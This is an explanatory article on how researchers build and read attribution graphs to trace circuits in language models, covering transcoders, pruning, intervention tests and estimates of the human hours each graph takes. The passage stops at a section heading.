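# Human analysis time as the limit on circuit tracing with attribution graphs

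## What is an attribution graph, and how does a researcher read one?

A large language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and each token is the result of a very long calculation. Developers can inspect every number in that calculation, but the numbers come without an explanation of what they represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations, and circuit tracing is one of their methods. In circuit tracing, software draws an attribution graph, which shows the internal steps by which the model arrived at one output token on one prompt. A person then interprets the graph and checks the interpretation with experiments on the model.

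Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, and reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. An experienced tracer needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt, according to an estimate that the LessWrong post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* takes from a video. Several groups have since tried to automate parts of the work.

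The standard introductory example comes from Lindsey and colleagues. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it might recall the answer from a nearly identical sentence in its training data. Both routes produce the same word, so the answer alone does not show which one the model used.

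### Why a single neuron is hard to read

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token position, a long list of numbers called the residual stream passes up through the stack, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, so whatever the model has computed at "Dallas" can reach the final word "is". The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds the result back to the stream.

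The neurons active on the Dallas prompt are hard to interpret individually because neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that each one is active on many unrelated kinds of text. Researchers usually explain this by superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. A neuron active on "Dallas" may or may not be related to Texas. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also note in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on the software library of that name, that many neurons have nonzero values most of the time, which makes it hard to say when a neuron is "on".

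In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons can be useful units of analysis, and that earlier comparisons should have used the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP's output vector. Using activations cut the number of units needed to account for a behaviour by a factor of about 100. With a better method of scoring each neuron's importance as well, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were enough to reproduce almost perfectly how the model matches verbs to subjects ("the parents are", "the parent is"). That is as few units as the learned alternatives need, but a person still has to make sense of each one. When Ameisen and colleagues had a language model score how interpretable different units were, their learned features clearly beat neurons, even after they discarded all the weakly active neurons.

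### Transcoders and features

Those learned features come from a transcoder. This is a second network that researchers train alongside a finished model. It receives the same input as an MLP layer and has to produce the same output, but it must do so through a much larger set of units, of which only a few may be active at once. The units are the features. For one layer the calculation is short:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x)

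ŷ = W_dec · a

x is the residual stream at that layer, and a is the list of feature activations. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, and the feature's input is the product of that vector with x. The JumpReLU function leaves the input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature also has a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, which the feature adds to the output when active. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the true MLP output, plus an activity penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given token.

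With so many more units available, concepts no longer have to share units, and many features are active on one recognisable kind of text or push toward one recognisable kind of output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used them to analyse the "greater-than" circuit in GPT2-small, an early OpenAI model, which uses this circuit to continue a phrase like "from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Ameisen and colleagues designed a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature takes its input at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers, whereas a feature in a per-layer transcoder writes only to the MLP output of its own layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average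 token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter. Models often repeat a signal layer after layer to keep it strong, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the original model does pass the signal from layer to layer, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder will not contain that chain, and a reader could miss a real part of the mechanism.

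### The replacement model

A replacement model replaces every MLP in the original model with the transcoder's version, so that its MLP steps consist of features, and leaves everything else unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues checked how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the two matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts, excluding easy cases where the original model was more than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

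A stand-in that is right half the time is not much use for explaining one particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model, which holds for a single prompt. They run the original model on the Dallas prompt and record the gap, at every layer and position, between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. They add each gap back in as a constant, called an error. They also record the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws from each earlier position, and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. They freeze both at their recorded values.

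After this repair, the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output probabilities as the original on that prompt. The repair guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts from it further away. The errors and attention patterns change with the prompt, so a researcher has to build a new local replacement model for each one. Because attention is frozen, the graph includes the information that moved from "Dallas" to "is" but does not explain why attention moved it.

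### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work on its prompt. It has four types of node.

- A feature node is one active feature at one token position. If the same feature is active on both "Dallas" and "is", it makes two nodes.
- An input node is one token of the prompt, such as "Dallas", in the form of the vector that the model assigns to it.
- An error node is the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce at one layer and position. It has edges going out but none coming in, and nobody can interpret it.
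- An output node is a candidate for the next token. "Austin" is the main one here. The circuit-tracer library includes the ten most likely candidates, or however many make up 95% of the probability if that is fewer.

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t, and its weight is the source's activation times the linear weight between the two:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The linear weight w(s→t) measures how well the source's decoder vector aligns with the target's encoder vector, summed over every path from source to target. A path may run directly through the residual stream or pass through attention from one position to another. For a cross-layer feature, the sum also covers every layer the feature writes to before the target. Input and error nodes have no activation, so the formula uses their vectors directly. The sign of an edge shows whether the source raises or lowers the target's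 value.

The edges into a feature add up to its input, which is not true of ordinary measures of importance. A feature's input is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. The residual stream is the sum of the token's own vector, everything that earlier features wrote, and the errors. Attention carries some of these terms across from other positions, and this is a fixed linear operation because the attention patterns and scaling factors are frozen. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the input splits exactly into one contribution per source, and each contribution is an edge. The only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature, which comes after the contributions are added.

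As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so the edge between them has weight 2. A "state" feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6, an error node contributes 0.3, and another feature with a negative weight contributes −0.4. The input to the "Texas" feature is then 2.5. If its threshold is lower than that, its activation is also 2.5, and this number is a factor in the weight of every edge that leaves it.

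### From the graph to an explanation

Software generates the graph without human judgement. For each feature and output node, it runs one backward pass, a calculation from that node back toward the input. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph by deleting nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, summed over all the paths through them. With the default settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, which often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

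The researcher does the rest by hand. Nodes have a layer and an index number but no name, so the researcher has to find out what each feature responds to. The interface shows snippets from a large collection of text, with the tokens where the feature was most active highlighted, plus some snippets where it was only weakly active. It also lists the output tokens that the feature raises or lowers most directly. The researcher reads these and writes a label for the feature.

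Some features are easy to label. Those in early layers are often active on one word or a family of similar words, and for the Dallas prompt they include features for the word "capital". Features in late layers often raise the probability of a particular token, and their labels usually begin with "say". For example, a "say Austin" feature makes "Austin" more likely as the next token, whatever text it is active on. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, such as those for things connected with Texas, and take longer to label. Often the researcher also has to look at a feature's neighbours in the graph to decide what it does.

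Researchers often mislabel features even when the subject is simple. Ameisen and colleagues studied how models add two-digit numbers, where they could compute each feature's behaviour on all 10,000 possible problems. When they used these results to check the labels they had written from text examples alone, they found that "numerous" labels were wrong. For instance, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because a 5 tended to follow in the examples, but the feature was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Researchers can't check a feature about Texas this way. Ameisen and colleagues also tried starting with labels written by a language model, but found human labels more reliable.

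A graph usually contains several features that play the same part on the prompt, and the researcher next merges these into a supernode. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model had to complete the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. On this prompt, all that mattered was that the word starts with D, and all three features fed the same later nodes, so they were merged into one supernode. On another prompt, the same features might need to be kept separate. Depending on the claim they want to make, researchers may group features that have similar text examples, similar effects on the output, or similar connections.

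It is not fully clear why a model needs so many near-duplicates, but part of the reason is that transcoder features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had narrower features.

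For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues made supernodes for "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Hanna and colleagues published an annotated graph of the same prompt for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They selected 22 feature nodes by hand and put 19 of them into five groups. The "Texas" group has six features, all at the token "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20. The "capital" group has five. One Texas feature, in layer 20, is active at both "Dallas" and "is", so it appears twice.

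With labels and groups in place, the researcher traces paths backward from the output. Selecting a node in the interface shows the nodes that contribute most to it. The researcher then selects one of those and repeats the step until reaching the words of the prompt. In the Claude graph, "Austin" gets support from the "say Austin" features and also directly from "Texas" and "say a capital". The "say Austin" features depend on "Texas" and "say a capital" together. "Texas" gets support from the "Dallas" features, with a smaller contribution from "state", and "say a capital" gets support from the word "capital".

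A researcher can now state a mechanism. On one path, Dallas leads to Texas. In parallel, the word "capital" activates features that favour the name of a capital. The two paths meet at the end of the prompt, and Austin is the token that both favour. The graph also has an edge that goes straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. This shortcut looks like recall of an association between the two cities. So Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both the two-step path and the shortcut, in parallel.

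### Testing the explanation

All of this describes the local replacement model and is still only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researcher changes the activity of chosen features in the original model and observes the effect on other features and on the answer. To suppress "Texas", for example, the researcher sets the activation of each feature in that supernode to a new value, uses the decoder vector to calculate how the MLP output would change, and puts the altered output into the original model, which then computes the rest.

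Cross-layer features complicate interventions because each one writes to many layers. Adding a feature's change separately at every layer would count some effects twice, since a change at layer 2 already alters what the model computes at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the altered MLP outputs for the whole range once, hold them fixed, and let the model run freely only after the last layer in the range.

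Researchers choose how far to turn a feature down or up by trial and error. Setting features to zero often does too little, so they commonly set them to a negative multiple of their original value. On the acronym prompt, setting the "say _A" supernode (features that favour an A in second place) to −1 times its normal activity barely changed the answer, but setting it to −5 times did change it. That supernode contained a single feature, compared with six in "say D_". The researchers suspect they need to overcompensate in this way because their features capture only part of the real mechanism.

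Lindsey and colleagues finished labeling and grouping the features before running any interventions on the Dallas prompt. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, "Texas" and "say Austin" became less active, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely changed "Texas." When they inhibited "say a capital," the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals.

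Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. If the graph has a direct edge from one feature to another, and the researcher measures the second feature inside the patched range of layers, the effect is guaranteed, because the experiment repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. Predictions about effects further along, especially on the answer, can fail, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. An effect of "Dallas" features on "Texas" features is therefore weak support for the two-step story, and a switch to a different state's capital is much stronger support.

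The most persuasive test was a swap. The researchers built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the matching groups, with "California" where "Texas" had been. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from other prompts:

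| Prompt that supplied the features | Features put in place of "Texas" | Model's answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| state containing Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| state containing Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| country containing Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

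Some of the features that did not stand for a US state had to be activated more strongly to change the answer. Pure recall does not easily explain this pattern, because the training data probably contains no sentence that places Dallas in the Byzantine Empire. The "Dallas" features stayed active throughout, so the shortcut was still available, but it did not keep the answer at Austin, at least against features set well above their normal strength.

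Others have repeated the analysis on open models. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features in Gemma-2 2B by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original value, presumably the value from the Oakland prompt, across layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. Arora and colleagues did a version of the experiment without a transcoder. They found small sets of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that took part in the step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the capital the model named.

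### Tools that anyone can use

Tracing a circuit no longer requires access to Anthropic's internal software. In May 2025 the company released circuit-tracer, a free library written by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of its fellowship programme (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library builds graphs, displays them and runs interventions. The release also put the method on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, where a visitor can type a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds without installing anything. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page includes a ready-made graph for the Dallas prompt.

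Use of the site grew quickly, and by August 2025 visitors had made more than 7,000 graphs, according to *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three smaller groups. That month Neuronpedia also added steering, which let visitors run interventions in the browser. The library has since added larger models, and its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists Google's Gemma-3 up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. In April 2026 *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model, that include nodes for attention as well as for MLP features, and demonstrated them on the Dallas prompt.

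Neuronpedia also gives each feature a label written by a language model. The label's quality depends a good deal on the information the language model is given. In the "say a capital city" group of the Gemma graph, feature 5943 in layer 21 had a label that mixed locations, political words and code. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a newer labelling method that also gives the language model the tokens a feature promotes, which changed the label to "cities". The new label is accurate, but it omits what matters on this prompt, that the feature belongs with those favouring capitals. A person has to notice that and group the feature by hand, which in the circuit-tracer interface means holding down the G key and clicking on the nodes one after another.

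## How many hours does one graph take, and how often does it yield an explanation?

Software can draw an attribution graph in seconds, but a person then needs hours to understand it. The published estimates of this time come from a handful of researchers, most of them at Anthropic, and none comes from a timed study.

### The published time estimates

The simplest estimate is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers released with the two papers. Anthropic wrote that understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words.

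Lindsey and colleagues wrote in their paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku that, when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up validation can take longer, but they gave no figure for it. Validation may be why the summary for general readers gives the higher number.

The third estimate, two hours per prompt, comes from a video. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, identify it as the first part of *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a tutorial series that Neuronpedia announced in August 2025. The speakers were Lindsey and Ameisen of Anthropic, Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Lindsey and Ameisen are also first authors on Anthropic's two papers, so the video is not an independent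 check on those papers.

Papers from 2026 repeat the same numbers. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) write in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, citing Lindsey and colleagues. But Lindsey and colleagues were estimating how long it takes for the overall picture to become clear, which requires less work than full annotation. The June 2026 version of Birardi and Paulo's paper still relies on the video. Nobody seems to have published a new first-hand estimate in 2026.

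These are all recollections by experts. Nobody has recorded how long a defined set of graphs took to read, or how much the time varies between readers or prompts. The experts at Anthropic also had unusual advantages, since they built the interface they used and had a transcoder with 30 million features. A newcomer working on an open model would probably be slower. In their joint post with other laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues listed as an open question how to measure the time from noticing a new behaviour to finding and validating the correct explanation.

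### How solid is the one-quarter success rate?

The evidence for the success rate is weaker still. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the prompts they tried gave a "satisfying" insight, but described the rate as "difficult to quantify precisely". They did not report how many prompts they tried or what they counted as satisfying. They presumably chose prompts on which they hoped to see something interesting, so the rate for randomly chosen text could be quite different.

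Readers can't check the success rate against the published case studies, because the researchers chose cases that had worked and call the sample biased. They also say that even these cases explain only a small fraction of what the model is doing, so a "satisfying" explanation is still incomplete.

Successes are hard to count. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a rhyme word that Claude had selected before starting the line in about half of the rhyming poems examined. The paper suggests that in the other half, the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words, which would be a failure of the tool, or Claude may not always plan its rhymes, in which case a graph without planning features is correct. To calculate a success rate, a researcher would have to decide which of these had happened in each poem.

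There is even less evidence for open models. Lindsey and colleagues reported in the joint post that graphs from several groups were generally sensible, with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces, but they did not report how often a graph yielded an explanation.

### Where the time goes

Analyzing a graph takes a long time mostly because the graph is large. If a pruned graph has 300 nodes and a researcher spends 90 minutes on it, each node gets 18 seconds, which is not enough time to read a feature's text examples, let alone follow its edges. So a researcher who finishes in one to two hours has skipped most of the graph, and much of the skill is in choosing which nodes to skip.

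Birardi and Paulo kept 1,182 features in their graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2 2B. The hand-annotated graph of the same prompt on Neuronpedia has 21. Patel and colleagues examined 15 hand-annotated graphs from the circuit-tracer library, which averaged about 34 grouped features each, in six or seven groups. If a graph like that took 90 minutes, the researcher would have spent a little under three minutes on each grouped feature, including the time to find it.

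Influence scores only partly help with the choice, because a feature can have a large effect on the answer and still be uninteresting. In addition problems, many features represent only the fact that the prompt involves numbers, and many others make the model more likely to answer with a number. The model relies on these features, but they do not explain how it arrives at 95 for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues call such circuits "boring" and say they make up a large fraction of most graphs. The same feature is also often active on several neighbouring tokens, and the researcher has to notice that the resulting nodes, which usually have much the same edges, are duplicates.

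In the middle layers, where labelling is slowest, the text examples can mislead. One of the Texas features in Claude's graph for the Dallas prompt is active on text about law and government in Texas. The researchers treated it as a Texas feature because the legal part does not matter on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues put a feature in their "Michael Jordan" group even though it was more active on the word "synergy" than on the name, because only the connection to Jordan mattered on that prompt. Text examples can also mislead in late layers. The Dallas graph includes a feature that is active just before the word "Austin" but makes "Austin" less likely. Someone who read only the text examples would probably label it "say Austin" and get its effect backwards.

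These judgements depend on the prompt, so the work on one graph does not carry over fully to the next. The feature for Texas law would need to be interpreted differently on a question about Texas courts. A second prompt may also activate different features from the same family, so the researcher has to group them again.

Ideally, the members of a group activate one another and push later nodes in the same direction. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features using their decoder vectors and their connections in the graph, but no method could produce all the kinds of group they needed. They grouped features by hand instead, which they describe as labor-intensive and likely to lose information.

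Even after labelling and grouping the features, the researcher has to decide when to stop tracing. Ameisen and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer research model completed with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of sports in general. Another starts at the name, activates features about basketball, and lowers the probability of "football". A researcher who found only the path from the name would have a correct explanation of only half the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues found several paths like this on almost every prompt they investigated. Because a graph has no obvious finishing point, any time estimate depends on how much of it the reader wants to understand.

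Newcomers also need time to learn the interface, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as "fairly complex", and none of the estimates include that time. A simpler interface would not necessarily help, because the current one was built to make the data manageable. The researchers found the raw graphs of little use without it and count it among their most important contributions.

Validation takes additional time. For each group, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions over different ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Some tests also need more graphs. In the swap experiment on the Dallas prompt, the researchers had to find replacement features in five other prompts. At an hour and a half per graph, five more graphs would add 7.5 hours. The actual time was probably shorter, since by then they knew what they were looking for, but a well-tested explanation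 can still take several times as long as a first reading.

### Why Anthropic still considers this fast

Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing a graph takes "drastically less" time than starting a research project from scratch. In such a project, a researcher usually guesses how the model does something and designs an experiment to test the guess. If the guess is wrong, the researcher has to make another and often build a new experiment, so the total time is roughly the number of guesses times the time needed to test each one. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), earlier circuit analyses typically required substantial time and several researchers.

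A researcher can use a graph without first guessing how the model produced its answer. When researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says they had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected Claude to improvise until the end of the second line and then pick a word that rhymed and made sense. But the graph for "rabbit" had features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". If they had tested only their original guess, they might have spent their time on the last few words and missed the features at the line break.

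The method first requires training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours. This is mostly machine time, and every later graph of the same model can use the same transcoder.

The comparison with a project from scratch still somewhat overstates the time graphs save. Earlier projects usually tried to explain how a model performs a whole task, such as working out which person in a sentence receives an object, and tested the explanation along the way. One to two hours with a graph gives a hypothesis about one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also give this estimate only for cases where the method works, and do not say how long they spent on the others.

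### What one explanation costs

The time per graph and the success rate are separate limits, but a researcher pays for both. If p is the share of graphs that give a satisfying account, there are (1 − p)/p failures for each success. The average cost is then:

hours per account = hours on the success + hours on each failure × (1 − p)/p

At a success rate of one in four, there are on average three failed graphs for each successful one. Those four graphs take 6 hours at 1.5 hours each, the midpoint of the one-to-two-hour estimate. This assumes that failures take as long as successes, which nobody has reported. The table keeps a successful graph at 1.5 hours and varies the success rate and the time a failed graph takes.

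| Time spent on each failed graph | Cost per account if 1 in 4 succeeds | Cost per account if 1 in 2 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1.5 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 3 hours | 10.5 hours | 4.5 hours |

The ten-minute row is possible if an experienced tracer can recognise a hopeless graph early. But some graphs that look hopeless after ten minutes might make sense after an hour, so giving up early could also lower the success rate. The three-hour row is also possible, since someone reading a confusing graph has no clear reason to stop. None of these figures include validation time.

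If failures take as long as successes, either halving the reading time or doubling the success rate reduces the average time per explanation to 3 hours. The two improvements are equally useful to a researcher looking for any interesting mechanism, who can simply try another prompt when one fails.

Someone who needs to explain one particular answer, such as an investigator asking why a model gave a user dangerous advice, can't switch to an easier prompt. At a success rate of one in four, the investigator has a 75% chance of getting no satisfying explanation, and reading the graph faster doesn't improve those odds. Some failures, such as those where the important step happens in attention, would remain however long anyone spent on the graph. Lindsey and colleagues are similarly cautious about safety audits, because they think there is a "very significant likelihood" that their present method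 would miss the computation that matters.

### Longer answers

Each graph covers one output token, and models write answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens. At 1.5 hours per graph, tracing every token of a 1,000-token answer would take a researcher 1,500 hours, or more than 37 forty-hour weeks. If one graph in four still yielded a satisfying explanation, the researcher would have explanations for about 250 of the tokens.

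The 1,500-hour estimate could be too high or too low. The 1.5-hour figure comes from work on short prompts, and graphs grow with the length of the text, so later tokens would probably take longer. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a researcher who had understood one graph could reuse some of its labels on the next. Many tokens are also routine, like the second half of a common word, and may need very little explanation.

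In practice nobody would trace every token. One graph was enough to reveal the planning in the poem, because the rhyme word was the obvious place to look. A long chain of reasoning may have no such obvious place, so the researcher would first have to spend time working out which of a thousand tokens reflect a real decision.

People already produce far more graphs than anyone is likely to read closely. When Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library, it included graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to study them. At 1.5 hours each, the first 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia would have taken 10,500 hours to read, about five years of full-time work for one person, though many were probably duplicates or quick experiments that nobody meant to study. Anthropic expected the problem to get worse with the thousands of words that modern models write while reasoning. It wrote that researchers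 would need a better method and better ways to make sense of the method's output, "perhaps with AI assistance".

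## How far can a graph be pruned before it stops explaining the answer?

Deleting nodes before anyone opens the graph can save hours of reading. Software already does this, and Anthropic's default settings remove about 90% of nodes. Pruning can go further, but each additional deletion loses more of the explanation than the last. On the one prompt for which Anthropic published a comparison, removing the first hundred nodes lost almost none of the explanation, but removing the last thirty lost a lot.

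### How the software chooses what to delete

To prune a graph, the software needs a measure of how much each node matters to the answer. A node's direct edge to the output is not enough, because much of its effect may pass through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore count every path:

1. Put the edge weights in a table with one row for each target node and one column for each source node, and take their absolute values. A feature that suppresses another then counts as much as one that supports it.
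2. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. Call this table A. An entry of 0.3 means that 30% of the target's input came from that source.
3. Add up the strength of all paths between each pair of nodes. The strength of a path is the product of the entries along it.
4. Calculate each node's influence, which is the total strength of its paths to the output. If the graph has several output tokens, weight each one by its probability.
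5. Rank the nodes by influence and keep them from the top down until they hold 80% of the total.
6. Recalculate A and the influences for the nodes that remain. Score each edge by multiplying its entry in A by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges until they hold 98% of the total score.

Step 3 needs only one matrix operation. The entries of A are the one-step paths, those of A² are the two-step paths, and so on, so the sum is

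B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Edges run only from earlier to later parts of the calculation, so no path can go on for ever and the terms eventually become zero. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I, which is why an inverse can replace the sum.

Suppose an output takes 0.6 of its input from feature f3, 0.3 from f1 and 0.1 from f2, and f3 takes 0.9 of its own input from f1 and 0.1 from f2.

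| Node | Direct path | Path through f3 | Influence | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.84 | 52.5% |
| f3 | 0.6 | none | 0.60 | 90% |
| f2 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.16 | 100% |

f3 has the strongest direct edge, but f1 has more influence because it also supplies most of f3's input. At a threshold of 0.8 the software keeps f1 and f3 and deletes f2. This assumes that it keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues printed stops just before the threshold and would keep only f1. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two rules differ by a single node.

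The influences in the table add up to 1.6 because f1 and f3 both get credit for f1's effect through f3. A threshold of 80% therefore doesn't mean that the remaining nodes account for 80% of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call that interpretation very rough, and say they chose both thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size.

On 20 prompts, researchers checked the ranking of features by influence by switching off each feature in turn in the original model and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. The researchers also compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect of switching it off, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of this agreement is built in, as with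 any effect measured inside the patched layers.

### Measuring what a pruned graph leaves out

When the software recalculates A after deleting f2, the output takes 0.67 of its input from f3 and 0.33 from f1, and these values don't show that f2 was removed. Ameisen and colleagues track what is missing with two scores that count both deleted nodes and whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce as errors.

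- The completeness score looks at each node separately. It is the share of the node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of errors, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for nodes that have more influence.
- The replacement score looks at whole paths. It is the share of the output's influence that a reader can follow back to the prompt through features, without ending at an error.

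In the example, suppose f1 gets all its input from the prompt. Deleting f2 removes a tenth of the input to both the output and f3. The replacement score is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.84, and the completeness score is about 0.93. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for every step, whereas an error anywhere along a path lowers the replacement score.

The gap between a graph's completeness and replacement scores grows as paths get longer. Ameisen and colleagues published graphs of a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", for which the answer is "telephone". The graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. A rough calculation shows why. If 80% of the input at each step is free of errors,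 a path of 2.3 steps, the cross-layer average, is free of errors about 60% of the time (0.8 to the power 2.3). For the per-layer average of 3.7 steps, the same calculation with 78% gives 40%. These averages come from other prompts, so the close match with the replacement scores is partly luck.

The scores also depend on how deleted nodes are counted. In their joint post, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add each deleted node's output to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Two deleted features that push in opposite directions can then cancel, so the loss looks smaller than if each were counted separately.

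The clearest evidence of what a graph loses through pruning is Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of four thresholds on one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of the made-up International Advanced Security Group. The last column of the table adds the time available per node if a person spends 90 minutes on the graph.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score | Time per node |
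|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 23 seconds |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 39 seconds |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 98 seconds |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 200 seconds |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.004 for every ten nodes removed. The loss per ten nodes rises to 0.016 between 137 and 55 nodes, and to 0.043 between 55 and 27. This fits the general pattern that Ameisen and colleagues report, in which pruning can cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the number of edges by a factor of about 500 while reducing completeness by only 20%.

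The table shows no obvious point at which the graph stops explaining the answer. The completeness score measures how much of the arithmetic is still in the graph, so a person could understand a graph that scores 0.58 or be baffled by one that scores 0.87. Ameisen and colleagues don't score the simplified diagrams they use to present their findings, because those diagrams deliberately leave out parts that the model needs but that nobody would find interesting.

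### Testing the features that remain

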